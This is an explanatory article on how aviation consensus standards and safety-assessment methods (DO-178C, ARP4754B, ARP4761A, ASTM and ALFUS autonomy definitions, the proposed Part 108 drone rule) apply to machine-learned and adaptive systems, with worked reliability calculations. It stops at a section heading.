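# Aerospace standards for autonomous systems, and what they cannot yet require of learning and adaptive behaviour

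## How aviation standards work and what they must say about a learning system

Aerospace standards are technical documents that set out how to design, build, test or describe aircraft, spacecraft and their equipment. Committees of engineers from manufacturers, regulators and research institutes write and agree on the text, which is why the field calls them consensus standards. The standards are not mandatory in themselves, but a regulator must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and the usual way to win approval is to show that the design team followed standards the regulator already trusts. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

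Most established standards were written for machines whose behaviour engineers decide in advance and write down. Companies now want to fly software whose behaviour came from training data, and some researchers want software that keeps changing in flight. How far the standards can be extended to such software depends on how they work and where their authority comes from.

### The bodies and their documents

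Six organisations publish the documents that matter most for autonomy in the air and in space.

| Organisation | What it is | Designations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE International | Engineering society based in the US; aircraft systems and safety | ARP (Aerospace Recommended Practice), AIR (Aerospace Information Report) |
| RTCA | US non-profit; avionics, airborne software, communications | DO ("document") |
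| EUROCAE | RTCA's European counterpart | ED (EUROCAE Document), ER (EUROCAE Report) |
| ASTM International | General standards body; light aircraft and drones | F, then a number and a year |
| AIAA | US professional society for aerospace engineers | S (standard), R (recommended practice), G (guide) |
| ECSS | Joint effort of European space agencies and industry | ECSS-E (engineering), ECSS-Q (product assurance) |

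The letters at the start of a document's name indicate whether a company can comply with it. An ARP gives advice on how to do a job, and a company can show that it followed it. An AIR or an ER gives background and analysis, so there is nothing to comply with. A letter at the end marks the revision, so DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, is the third revision of DO-178. ASTM uses the year instead, so F3264-24 is the 2024 edition of F3264.

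Many documents carry two numbers because an American and a European committee wrote them together. RTCA issued DO-178C in December 2011, and EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. SAE and EUROCAE are now jointly writing a standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. Most of these bodies sell their standards (ECSS gives its documents away), so much of the public discussion of what a standard contains relies on drafts, committee talks and regulators' papers.

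### How a voluntary text gains force

An airworthiness regulation typically states a required result, such as that equipment must perform its intended function and must not create an unacceptable hazard. The manufacturer must then prove that the equipment meets the requirement. A means of compliance is a method of proof that the regulator accepts.

The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance for airborne software. The circular is not mandatory, but a company that chooses this route must follow it "in all applicable respects". Under the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant using another method must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and obtain EASA's approval for that particular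 product. Few companies would choose to do this, so the voluntary guidance works much like a rule in practice.

Regulators review a committee's standard, and may change it, before accepting it. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) is a notice accepting ASTM F3264-24 for small aeroplanes, with changes. A 1995 law and a White House budget circular direct the FAA to help write consensus standards where appropriate, and its staff had worked with the ASTM committee. The FAA still reviewed the result against 65 sections of its small-aeroplane regulations and made changes. It replaced every "shall" with "must" and rewrote clauses on lightning protection and the residual strength of damaged structure. It rejected ASTM's tables showing which aircraft certain equipment requirements apply to, and left that decision to its own policy division. It also accepted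 only the editions that F3264-24 lists, so a later ASTM revision is not accepted until the FAA reviews it.

In the same notice, the FAA warned that the accepted methods may not cover novel designs, such as unmanned aeroplanes, and that applicants may then have to propose their own methods. Machine learning is in roughly that position. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, designers work out new methods and agree them with the agency as they go, and the resulting uncertainty is a barrier to the market.

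### Part 108: a rule built on standards

The FAA's proposed Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), would rely even more heavily on consensus standards. Under current rules, most commercial operators need an individual waiver for such flights. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* cites an industry estimate that only about 240 operators have permission. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025), and the docket shows more than a million comments.

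The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would generally stay at or below 400 feet. They could not carry people. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Industry committees would instead write standards for design, production and testing, and the FAA would decide whether to accept them. A manufacturer would test its drone against the accepted standards and then submit a declaration of compliance. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) contrasts this step with traditional type certification, in which the FAA examines and approves an aircraft design. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA would still have to approve each declaration. According to *Flying*, the standards would also cover ground control stations and fleet management software.

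The approach promises speed and lower cost but raises doubts about whether the FAA could supervise the result. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the rule but finds little in the proposal on maintenance standards, and argues that routine flights without enough inspection capacity would undermine public confidence. If the detailed design requirements are in consensus standards, and those standards contain nothing useful about trained software, the approval of a drone with a neural network on board will have a gap unless the FAA notices and fills it, as it did with ASTM's lightning clauses.

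The rule is late. An executive order called for a final version within 240 days, which DLA Piper calculated as 2 April 2026. The FAA sent its final text to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant regulations, on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the substance was not public at that point. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The 2025 proposal therefore remains the best guide to the rule, though the final version may differ.

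### From aircraft function to item

Flight testing alone cannot practically show that a system is safe enough for a large airliner. In the Part 108 proposal, the FAA suggested a minimum of 150 failure-free flight hours, Flying reported. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. A failure-free run of 150 hours therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than once every 50 hours on average. For a large airliner, regulators want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by the same method would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

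Aviation uses development assurance, which consists of planned activities during design that give confidence that engineers have found and removed their own errors. The FAA describes DO-178C as guidance made up of objectives, activities that can satisfy each objective, and evidence that the developer has satisfied it. The regulator judges this evidence as well as the finished product.

Engineers start with the functions of the whole aircraft, such as staying clear of other traffic, and group them into systems, such as one that spots nearby aircraft by camera and commands a turn. They then set requirements for each system's items, the individual pieces of hardware and software, such as the camera's electronics and the program that processes its images. The requirements become more detailed at each step. Testing follows the reverse order, showing that each item meets its requirements, then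 that the items work together as a system, and finally that the system does its job on the aircraft.

How much evidence the regulator requires depends on how severe a failure could be. A functional hazard assessment, done near the start, lists each function, what would happen if it failed, and how severe that would be. The severity sets the minimum development assurance level (DAL).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
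| --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: typically loss of the aircraft and many deaths |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier crew workload |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin |
| E | No effect on safety |

Each function and item gets a level that depends on what the aircraft does with its output, not on how sophisticated the software is. A neural network that draws a box around distant traffic on a display, for a pilot who is also looking out of the window, might get a modest level. If the same network steered an aircraft with nobody on board, the level could be A.

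The problem with a trained network arises at the bottom of the chain. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to a line of code and name the requirement it serves. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusted, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. The FAA writes in the roadmap that conventional techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". On *Technical Discipline*, the page for its machine-learning specialist, the agency states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

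### Automatic, autonomous, learned, learning

People use these four words loosely, and they describe different things.

An automatic system carries out responses that its designers fixed beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds 10,000 feet. An autonomous system chooses what to do, without a person directing it, in situations its designers did not list one by one. The boundary is fuzzy, and standards bodies draw it in different places. The distinction concerns who makes the decision and is independent of machine learning. Engineers can write an autonomous planner entirely by hand, while a network trained on data to spot traffic may only draw boxes on a display, without deciding where the aircraft goes.

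A learned system is trained and then frozen before use, while a learning system keeps changing its behaviour from data in service. Some specialists call these "off-line" and "on-line" learning. The FAA's roadmap separates the two because the designer directly controls a learned algorithm, whereas a learning one adapts in the operational environment. Developers can complete the assurance of a learned system during design and validation, according to the FAA, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system might adapt for the worse after approval, which the FAA says could weaken its "original safety profile" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). Some flight controllers, known as adaptive controllers, also adjust their own parameters in the air, but they do so by a fixed rule and need not involve machine learning.

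Models also differ in how they are trained. In supervised learning, people supply examples together with the right answers. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a traffic detector that trains on images in which humans have labelled the aeroplanes, birds and drones. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Training pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward. Because a reward scores results without fixing the correct output for each input, as a supervised example does, the agent can earn it in ways that nobody intended. Developers can freeze a model from either kind of training, so a reinforcement-learning agent may well be a learned system and not a learning one. The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only frozen models from supervised learning.

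A frozen neural network is usually deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, although engineers sometimes assume that only ordinary software works this way. Chance enters during training, when the program picks random starting weights and shuffles the examples. Afterwards the weights are constants. Running the network means multiplying the input by those constants, adding up the products, applying a fixed formula to each sum, and repeating this layer by layer. This procedure is random only if the designer deliberately adds a random step.

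The Air Current adds the condition that the network run on suitable equipment because some hardware can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor that splits a sum among many parallel units may add the parts in a different order from one run to the next. If the order is fixed, the outputs repeat exactly.

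Determinism helps testers because a failure found in testing will recur on the same input, but it does not make the network predictable on untested inputs. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Testers will see almost none of them, and a network that handles one image correctly may fail on another that looks the same to a person.

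### Six questions for any standard

Whether a standard is adequate for a learned or learning system depends on what it lets a regulator require, which can be assessed with six questions.

1. Can it require a statement of the intended function when only examples define that function? Nobody has written down what an aeroplane looks like from every angle and distance. For the traffic detector, the labelled images do the work of a detailed requirement, so an error in the labels is in effect an error in the requirements.

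2. Can it require the developer to state the conditions and data to be covered? Engineers call the conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. Five conditions, such as light, weather, distance, background and closing speed, with ten values each already make 100,000 combinations, and a set of training images may miss many of them.

3. Can it set a required level of performance on unseen inputs? Specialists call this generalisation. The arithmetic of the clean test flight applies here too: no errors in n independent test images puts the error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That holds only if the test images resemble what the camera will meet in service.

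4. Can it require evidence that unintended behaviour is absent? In ordinary software, reviewers can hunt for code that serves no requirement and remove it. A network offers no such leftovers to find, since the same weights take part in right and wrong answers alike.

5. Can it settle what may change after approval? When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA expects an analysis of how far the change reaches and which checks the developer must repeat. Retraining can shift every weight in a network at once. A learning system changes with no developer there to do the analysis.

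6. Can it define the human's role? As automation takes over tasks, the FAA argues in its roadmap, responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer. Under the Part 108 proposal a flight coordinator would watch over the aircraft and step in if necessary, without needing a pilot's certificate, and a delivery company with an ordinary permit could have up to 100 drones active at once. Somebody has to specify what that person can see, what they can override, and how many seconds they have to do it.

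## What SAE, ASTM and AIAA documents say autonomy is

Before a committee can write requirements for autonomous aircraft, its members have to agree on which aircraft they mean. This is difficult for cases like a delivery drone that flies a planned route to a house, uses its camera to pick a clear patch of garden and lands there, while an operator in a distant control room watches and can order it to climb away.

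Whether this drone is autonomous depends on which definition is used. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), an American trade body, has collected several. Its sources include ASTM's 2019 technical report *Autonomy Design and Operations in Aviation* (TR1), a 2021 SAE draft, EASA, and JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones.

| Origin | What makes a system or flight autonomous | The delivery drone |
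| --- | --- | --- |
| ASTM, TR1 | It can, and may, decide on a new course of action without a predefined plan | Autonomous when it picks the site |
| SAE, draft AIR6987 | It receives a mission and accomplishes it, with or without further human interaction | Autonomous to some level |
| JARUS | By design, the pilot has no possibility of stepping in immediately | Not autonomous |
| EASA | It flies safely without a pilot's intervention, even in unforeseen emergencies | Not autonomous if it needs the operator in an emergency |

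The distinction between automatic and autonomous can have legal force. EASA allows automatic drones in its lowest-risk "open" category but bars autonomous ones, because they need more checking than that category provides.

### ALFUS and SAE's dictionary

SAE International's vocabulary for the field is ARP6128A, *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025). A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework in 2003, with members from the armed forces, government laboratories and defence contractors.

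*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. The ALFUS group had not decided whether to include learning in that list.

A washing machine finishes its cycle without human help, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why they rate a system on three axes:

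- **Mission complexity** covers the number and depth of subtasks, the precision they need, and how much the system must replan or work with others.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles and how fast they change. One proposed measure divides the number of choices open to the vehicle by the number that would succeed. In a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If no move works, it is infinite.
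- **Human independence** covers the share of the mission during which an operator is interacting with the system, the share of the plan that a person prepared, and the operator's workload.

An evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, scores each one against the metrics, and averages the scores up to the level of the whole mission. In an example from the framework, a ground vehicle's subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. Huang and colleagues calculate the subtask's score as (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. They also write that only weights of 0 and 1 are usable for now, which would give 7 if both metrics count. They suggest that the lowest score should govern in some cases, which would give 6.

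Huang and colleagues described ALFUS as an ongoing project, listed the weights among its unresolved issues, and thought a single overall number would probably oversimplify. A system rated 5, 5 and 5 on the three axes has the same total as one rated 2, 5 and 8, though the two may have little in common.

SAE is no longer developing ARP6128A, the vocabulary that grew out of this work. It reaffirmed the document in April 2019, after a committee reviewed the text and found it current. On 17 June 2025 it changed the status to "stabilized", which SAE International (2011) defines as "frozen at the last active revision level". SAE has not cancelled the document, which would mean it was unfit for use, and companies can still cite it.

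SAE International stabilized a specification for a heat-resistant alloy, saying the technology was mature and unlikely to change. It warned that the text would receive no more updates and might no longer represent standard industry practice. SAE's reasoning is sound for an alloy, but autonomy has changed a great deal since 2007. The stabilized autonomy vocabulary still rests on a framework whose developers had not decided how to treat learning.

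### ASTM's definitions

ASTM defines its general terms in F3060, *Standard Terminology for Aircraft* (2025), which serves its light-aircraft standards. Drone committees also rely on F3060, because ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) omits any term it already covers.

Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a US naval aviation summit that adopted the definitions in the 2020 edition as the most comprehensive available. In their account, an autonomous function has authority from a human to determine a new course of action when it has no predefined plan, using its understanding of its surroundings. An automated function follows rules and plans that people gave it. Three further terms describe the human's position:

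- With a human **in the loop**, the system needs a person's input to do its job.
- With a human **on the loop**, the system can act alone, but a person can guide it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, nobody can intervene.

The 2020 edition also defines "adaptive system", but Costello and Adams list the term without quoting the definition. Their description of machine learning does not clarify the term. They write that autonomous systems using machine learning improve through exposure to data, which could describe either a learned or a learning system.

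Their account of "non-deterministic" has a different problem, because it combines two properties: a single input has several possible outputs, and nobody can predict the system's exact behaviour from the input conditions. They add that autonomous functions are typically non-deterministic. A frozen neural network is usually unpredictable in this sense but gives only one output for a given input, so the term only partly fits it.

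### From levels to functions

Four ASTM committees, covering light sport aircraft, drones, aircraft systems and general aviation, sponsored TR1 as a guide for later standards. In AIA's explanation of the report's framework, an analyst examines the aircraft function by function instead of giving the whole aircraft one level of autonomy. One list of pilot functions, from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, has nine entries, including navigation, communication, take-off and landing, and emergency procedures. For each function, the analyst records what the on-board system, the remote system and any human on board will do, normally and when something goes wrong, and who has final authority. Requirements are then set for each function.

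This is more useful than a single overall level because it shows questions that the level leaves out. For example, the delivery drone's operator can cancel a landing only while the radio link works, so someone must decide in advance whether the drone may keep choosing its own landing site if the link drops.

In February 2021, ASTM began turning the framework into a method under work item WK76044, *New Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2021). ASTM aimed to give consistent guidance on analysing system requirements and presenting them to regulators. A guide with the same title is now on sale as F3758-26, *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026). An applicant can use the results of the guide's analyses in technical familiarisation, the meetings in which a company introduces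 its design to the certifying authority. The results give both sides a shared vocabulary, but the two sides still have to agree on what the aircraft must achieve.

The same ASTM committee has examined rules that assume a pilot on board. According to AIA, the committee identified about 115 of the more than 3,000 subparagraphs in Part 91, the general US operating rules, as potentially large barriers to autonomy, and about 370 more as hurdles. A white paper from ASTM (2025) explains how designers of uncrewed aircraft can meet the safety intent of small-aeroplane rules that refer to a "pilot" or "flightcrew".

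### Rating the delivery drone

Suppose the drone's flight lasts 20 minutes and the operator spends two of them, or 10%, interacting with it. Huang and colleagues give a table of levels from 0 to 10, with descriptions for levels 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. Operator interaction of 10% is in the range given for level 7 on human independence, while landing a single vehicle with limited replanning fits level 4 on mission complexity.

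The garden is harder to rate. Level 4 is for a dynamic but simple environment with medium risk, and level 7 is for a highly dynamic and complex one with high risk. One evaluator might see a dog and a washing line and choose 5, while another might choose 6.

If the drone can see 40 patches large enough to land on and 8 of them are safe, the ratio of choices is 5, but Huang and colleagues had not yet defined a scale for converting ratios into scores. A requirement would also have to state which patches count as safe, whereas the calculation assumes that somebody has already decided this.

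So the drone rates about 4 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 7 for independence. A buyer could put the 7 in a contract and check it by timing the operator. This would test how much work the operator does, but not how safely the drone lands. A drone that lands dangerously once in ten deliveries would get the same score as one that does so once in a million if their operators spent the same two minutes on each flight. An operator who stopped paying attention would raise the score. Huang and colleagues put tolerances, repeatability and safety margins in the mission goals, which the customer has to write separately.

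In ASTM's vocabulary, the drone is automatic on its planned route and autonomous when it picks a landing site, and it has a human on the loop. A tester could confirm that the operator's cancel command works, but those labels don't specify how far the drone must stay from a child, what light it must work in, or how often it may be wrong. EASA's levels of AI and the autonomy levels in Europe's spacecraft standards also sort systems by how people and machines divide the work.

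A more testable requirement would be that, in daylight and with wind below 10 metres per second, the drone shall choose a landing site with no person or animal within 5 metres, and shall fail to do so less than once in 1,000 landings. These figures are invented, but a tester could use each one. About 3,000 representative landings without a failure would support the required failure rate with 95% confidence.

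### Autonomous Task Elements

A proposal for a US military standard starts from measurable performance of this kind. Preston (2020), in *Concept for an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)*, outlined a method for deciding how much supervision an autonomous military aircraft needs:

1. Engineers define representative jobs, called Autonomous Task Elements. Each has an objective, a description and performance standards with metrics.
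2. They assess how well the system can meet those standards and express the result as a risk.
3. They compare the risk with the limits set for the operation.
4. The probability of failing to meet the limits determines the acceptable level of autonomy for that task.

The assessment therefore determines the level of autonomy. Suppose the limit for the landing task is one failure in 50 when an operator approves each site, and one in 1,000 when nobody does. The drone could land with approval after 150 trials without a failure, but would need about 3,000 to land without it. If it performed badly, its permitted autonomy would fall, whereas under ALFUS a poor landing record need not affect its independence score.

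Preston modelled the method on ADS-33E, a US Army specification that assigns levels of handling qualities to military rotorcraft from measurable flight performance. A helicopter's response to its controls usually changes fairly smoothly with speed and load, so a set of standard manoeuvres also shows a good deal about how it responds in the conditions between them. The analogy is weaker for learned systems because a network's behaviour need not change smoothly from one image to the next. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on who chose the test gardens and how well those gardens matched the real ones.

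### AIAA's list of gaps

AIAA appears to have no published standard on autonomy. None of its listed standards committees covers the subject; they range from pressure vessels and wind-tunnel measurement to astrodynamics and satellite servicing. The list is not conclusive, because AIAA's technical committees can also originate standards. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper by an AIAA task force, provides stronger evidence. Its annex of existing standards and guidance contains documents from SAE, RTCA, ASTM, EASA and US government bodies, but none from AIAA. The task force recommends working with ASTM and RTCA to adapt and expand standards.

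It defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority", either independently or with limited outside control. The definition does not require machine learning. The task force lists gaps in assurance under two headings, one for systems with machine learning components and one for verification in general.

The machine-learning list has six entries. First, engineers describe the layers of a system in different ways and with different assumptions, which they often fail to state. Second, many autonomous components working together can produce behaviour that nobody planned. Third, designers do not yet know how to replace one layer without losing the assurance of the whole system. Fourth, learned perception is so hard to verify that systems need architectures that keep the outcome safe. Fifth, systems need to detect and respond to failures faster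 than people can. Sixth, teams of several vehicles, or of vehicles and people, are harder to assure than a single vehicle.

Only the entry on perception is specific to machine learning. A drone running entirely on handwritten rules could have the other five problems. Earlier in the paper, the task force mentions machine-learning components that may continue to adapt over the life of the vehicle and refers the reader to this list for that gap, but none of the six entries deals with it.

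The general list concerns the approval process. Government buyers fix requirements at the start of long programmes and make later changes expensive. Standard verification methods can take a lot of work without showing that a complex autonomous system is safe. Certification focuses on proving safety, but the task force thinks it should focus on identifying and managing risks. Engineers also need better methods of run-time assurance (the subject of ASTM F3269) that do not restrict the aircraft more than necessary.

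Managing risk requires measuring it, and the task force is unsure whether there is a general way to do so. Safety engineers usually combine the severity of a failure with its probability. The task force accepts severity but doubts that probability suits software. Unlike Costello and Adams, it expects a finished neural-network controller to be deterministic, but it is concerned that a slightly different situation could produce a drastically different action.

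That is a good reason to distrust failure rates borrowed from hardware, but it does not rule out probability. Because gardens vary, even a drone with an unchanging network has some rate of bad landings across the gardens it visits, and engineers could estimate that rate from representative trials.

The proposed shift from proving safety to managing risk would also be easier for the armed forces than for airlines. Costello and Adams point out that US military authorities may formally accept the risk of software that has not completed its required assurance tasks. Civil certification has no such option, and an aircraft whose software falls short may not be certified. The AIAA task force considers existing engineering processes, including SAE's ARP4754B, sound, but warns that tracing requirements into an AI model and back out may be impossible.

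## System safety: ARP4754B and ARP4761A

ARP4754B is SAE's recommended practice for developing a whole aircraft and its systems, and the AIAA task force considers it sound. SAE first issued the practice in 1996 and published the current revision on 20 December 2023, together with ARP4761A, its companion on safety assessment. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) includes validation (checking that the requirements are correct and complete) and verification (checking that the design meets them). It leaves software to DO-178C, electronic hardware to DO-254 and safety assessment to ARP4761A. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers new and changed designs, and refers readers elsewhere for aircraft already in service.

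Two regulators describe the method in documents that are free to read. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is an advisory circular for large aeroplanes. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) reprints many definitions from ED-79B, the European equivalent of ARP4754B.

Suppose a passenger aircraft has a camera in its nose. A neural network searches each image for other aircraft, ordinary software checks whether a detection persists over several images, and a loudspeaker warns the crew. *AirTrack* (2022) describes flying such a system on a Cessna 182 and on a drone with a helicopter approaching it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) studies another from the Swiss company Daedalean. The classifications and failure rates below for the passenger aircraft's camera are invented.

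### Functional hazard assessment

In the functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen if the function "warn the crew of nearby traffic" stopped or went wrong. Each answer is a failure condition, which they assign to one of five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

| Failure condition | Effect | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings stop and the crew know it | The pilots look out of the window more | Minor |
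| A warning sounds with no traffic there | Distraction, perhaps a needless turn | Minor, or major near the ground |
| Real traffic approaches and no warning sounds | A significant loss of safety margin | Major |

The severity of a silent miss depends on what else protects the aircraft. Engineers may consider other systems that do the same job and the crew's ability to see the traffic and turn. They may not assign a probability to crew error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots make mistakes. A manufacturer therefore cannot relax the camera's target tenfold by claiming that pilots will catch nine misses in ten. With no pilot on board, a silent miss could be classified as catastrophic, a category that includes any failure condition that would kill two or more people.

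### Probability targets

Failure conditions in more severe classes must be rarer. The FAA gives each class a probability term and an approximate figure, averaged over all flight hours of the aircraft type.

| Class | Permitted frequency | Probability per flight hour | Usual function level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
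| Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from aircraft systems. This left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system hazards together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the figure because the resulting safety record has been acceptable. It also warns that meeting the number is not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

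The targets are per flight hour, but a traffic detector succeeds or fails per encounter. If the aircraft meets conflicting traffic once in 1,000 flight hours, the camera could miss one encounter in 100 and still meet the target for a major failure condition, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The manufacturer would have to justify the encounter rate. For a condition that the aircraft is designed to handle, the FAA usually expects the applicant to assume a probability of 1 unless statistically valid data show that the condition is rarer. Without such data, a manufacturer that assumes one encounter per flight hour can allow the camera to miss only one encounter in 100,000.

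### Assurance levels for functions and items

A silent miss is a major failure condition, so the warning function starts at level C. Each item that could cause a silent miss by itself, including the software that runs the network, also starts at level C.

An item's level depends on the severity of a failure and on the protection the architecture provides, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers the previous revision, ARP4754A. If an independent radar also warned the crew, a mistake in the network could no longer prevent every warning, and the manufacturer could argue for a lower level.

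*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis of an aircraft on approach to a runway. An erroneous latitude is classified as hazardous, which requires assurance level B and a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per approach. Because the trained runway detector contributes to the position estimate but does not move the controls, failing to detect the runway is classified as major, with level C and a limit of 10⁻⁴. The detector is therefore allowed to fail a thousand times as often as the function it serves, provided that the rest of the system catches its mistakes.

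The level assigned to a given severity also depends on the kind of aircraft. For vertical take-off aircraft, EASA allows level A, B or C for functions that contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, depending on the aircraft's certification category.

### From preliminary to final safety assessment

Once engineers have a proposed design, they carry out a preliminary system safety assessment to check whether the design could meet the targets. They often draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure condition and works down to the component failures that could cause it.

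The target for a silent miss is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose the engineers allow 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a camera that freezes unnoticed, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a computer fault and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a dead loudspeaker. Any one of these failures is enough to cause a silent miss, so their probabilities add up to 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the target.

If the aircraft had two cameras, both would have to fail. If each had a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing on a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. This multiplication is valid only if the cameras fail independently, so engineers look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or ice on both lenses. The FAA treats several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. A second camera would not help if both cameras fed copies of the same network and that network could not recognise another aircraft.

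Some failures stay hidden until something else goes wrong. If a hidden failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must eliminate it if practical. For any that remain, the FAA accepts a limit of 1/1,000 on the product of the failure rate and the time the failure may go unnoticed. On an uncrewed aircraft, a lens heater that fails once in 10,000 hours would need a check at least every 10 hours.

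The final system safety assessment replaces the planned figures with evidence. Engineers check that the hardware achieves its failure rates, that parts assumed to be independent are so, and that each item's developers worked to the assigned level. The FAA expects them to explain how they classified each failure condition, give the sources of their failure rates and support their assumptions.

### Failures get numbers and errors get process

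The fault tree for the silent miss has no branch for a software mistake because ARP4761A excludes such mistakes from the calculation by design.

In the ED-79B definitions that EASA reprints, a failure is an occurrence after which something "can no longer function as intended". An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or one made by people building, flying or maintaining the aircraft. According to a note, errors may cause failures "but are not considered to be Failures".

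Hardware breaks because of heat, vibration and age, and a manufacturer can test thousands of identical parts to measure how often they fail. A software error is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Engineers can correct the error once they know about it, so a failure rate would describe a defect they ought to remove.

Engineers used to look for design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA says this may be impossible for complex, connected systems because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical because there are too many tests. Development assurance takes the place of the missing tests. Its levels indicate which development tasks were carried out, not a probability of failure, so classing software as Level C does not amount to a claim that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

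### Where a trained model's wrong answers belong

If the network misses a white glider against a cloud, the miss is not a random hardware failure. No hardware has broken, and the same image would produce the same miss on a new computer. The network still works as it did before, and it may never have been able to detect white gliders against cloud.

A neural network's wrong answer looks more like a design error, and engineers can sometimes trace it to a mistake in the data. Cima and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell dogs from wolves that relied on the snow in the picture. A development team could replace those pictures and retrain. But development assurance is about removing errors, and no team expects to remove every wrong answer from an image detector. The team ships the network knowing that some will remain, and safety engineers cannot find out how many by following the process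 more carefully.

The network still has a rate of wrong answers across the situations it meets, like the delivery drone's rate of bad landings. Let f(x) be the network's answer to input x, and let y be the right answer. The probability of a wrong answer is

P(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x),

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the chance of meeting x in service. In other words, it is the total share of service inputs that the network gets wrong.

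Suppose the network misses every aircraft that appears in front of snowy mountains and detects all others. If 2% of aircraft appear in front of such mountains, it misses 2% of them. On an Alpine route where 30% do, it misses 30% with the same weights. A network's failure rate therefore depends on the operational design domain and on how common each condition is within it.

Ordinary software bugs also have a frequency in this sense, but trained models still warrant special treatment because their errors are harder to remove. Engineers can usually correct a known bug and show that it has gone. Retraining a network on white gliders may fix its errors on them but cause errors on something else, and some errors will remain in any case. A safety assessment that leaves these errors out of the fault tree would give the same total, 6 × 10⁻⁶, whether the network misses one aircraft in 10,000 or one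 in ten.

### Deriving a network's requirements from a safety target

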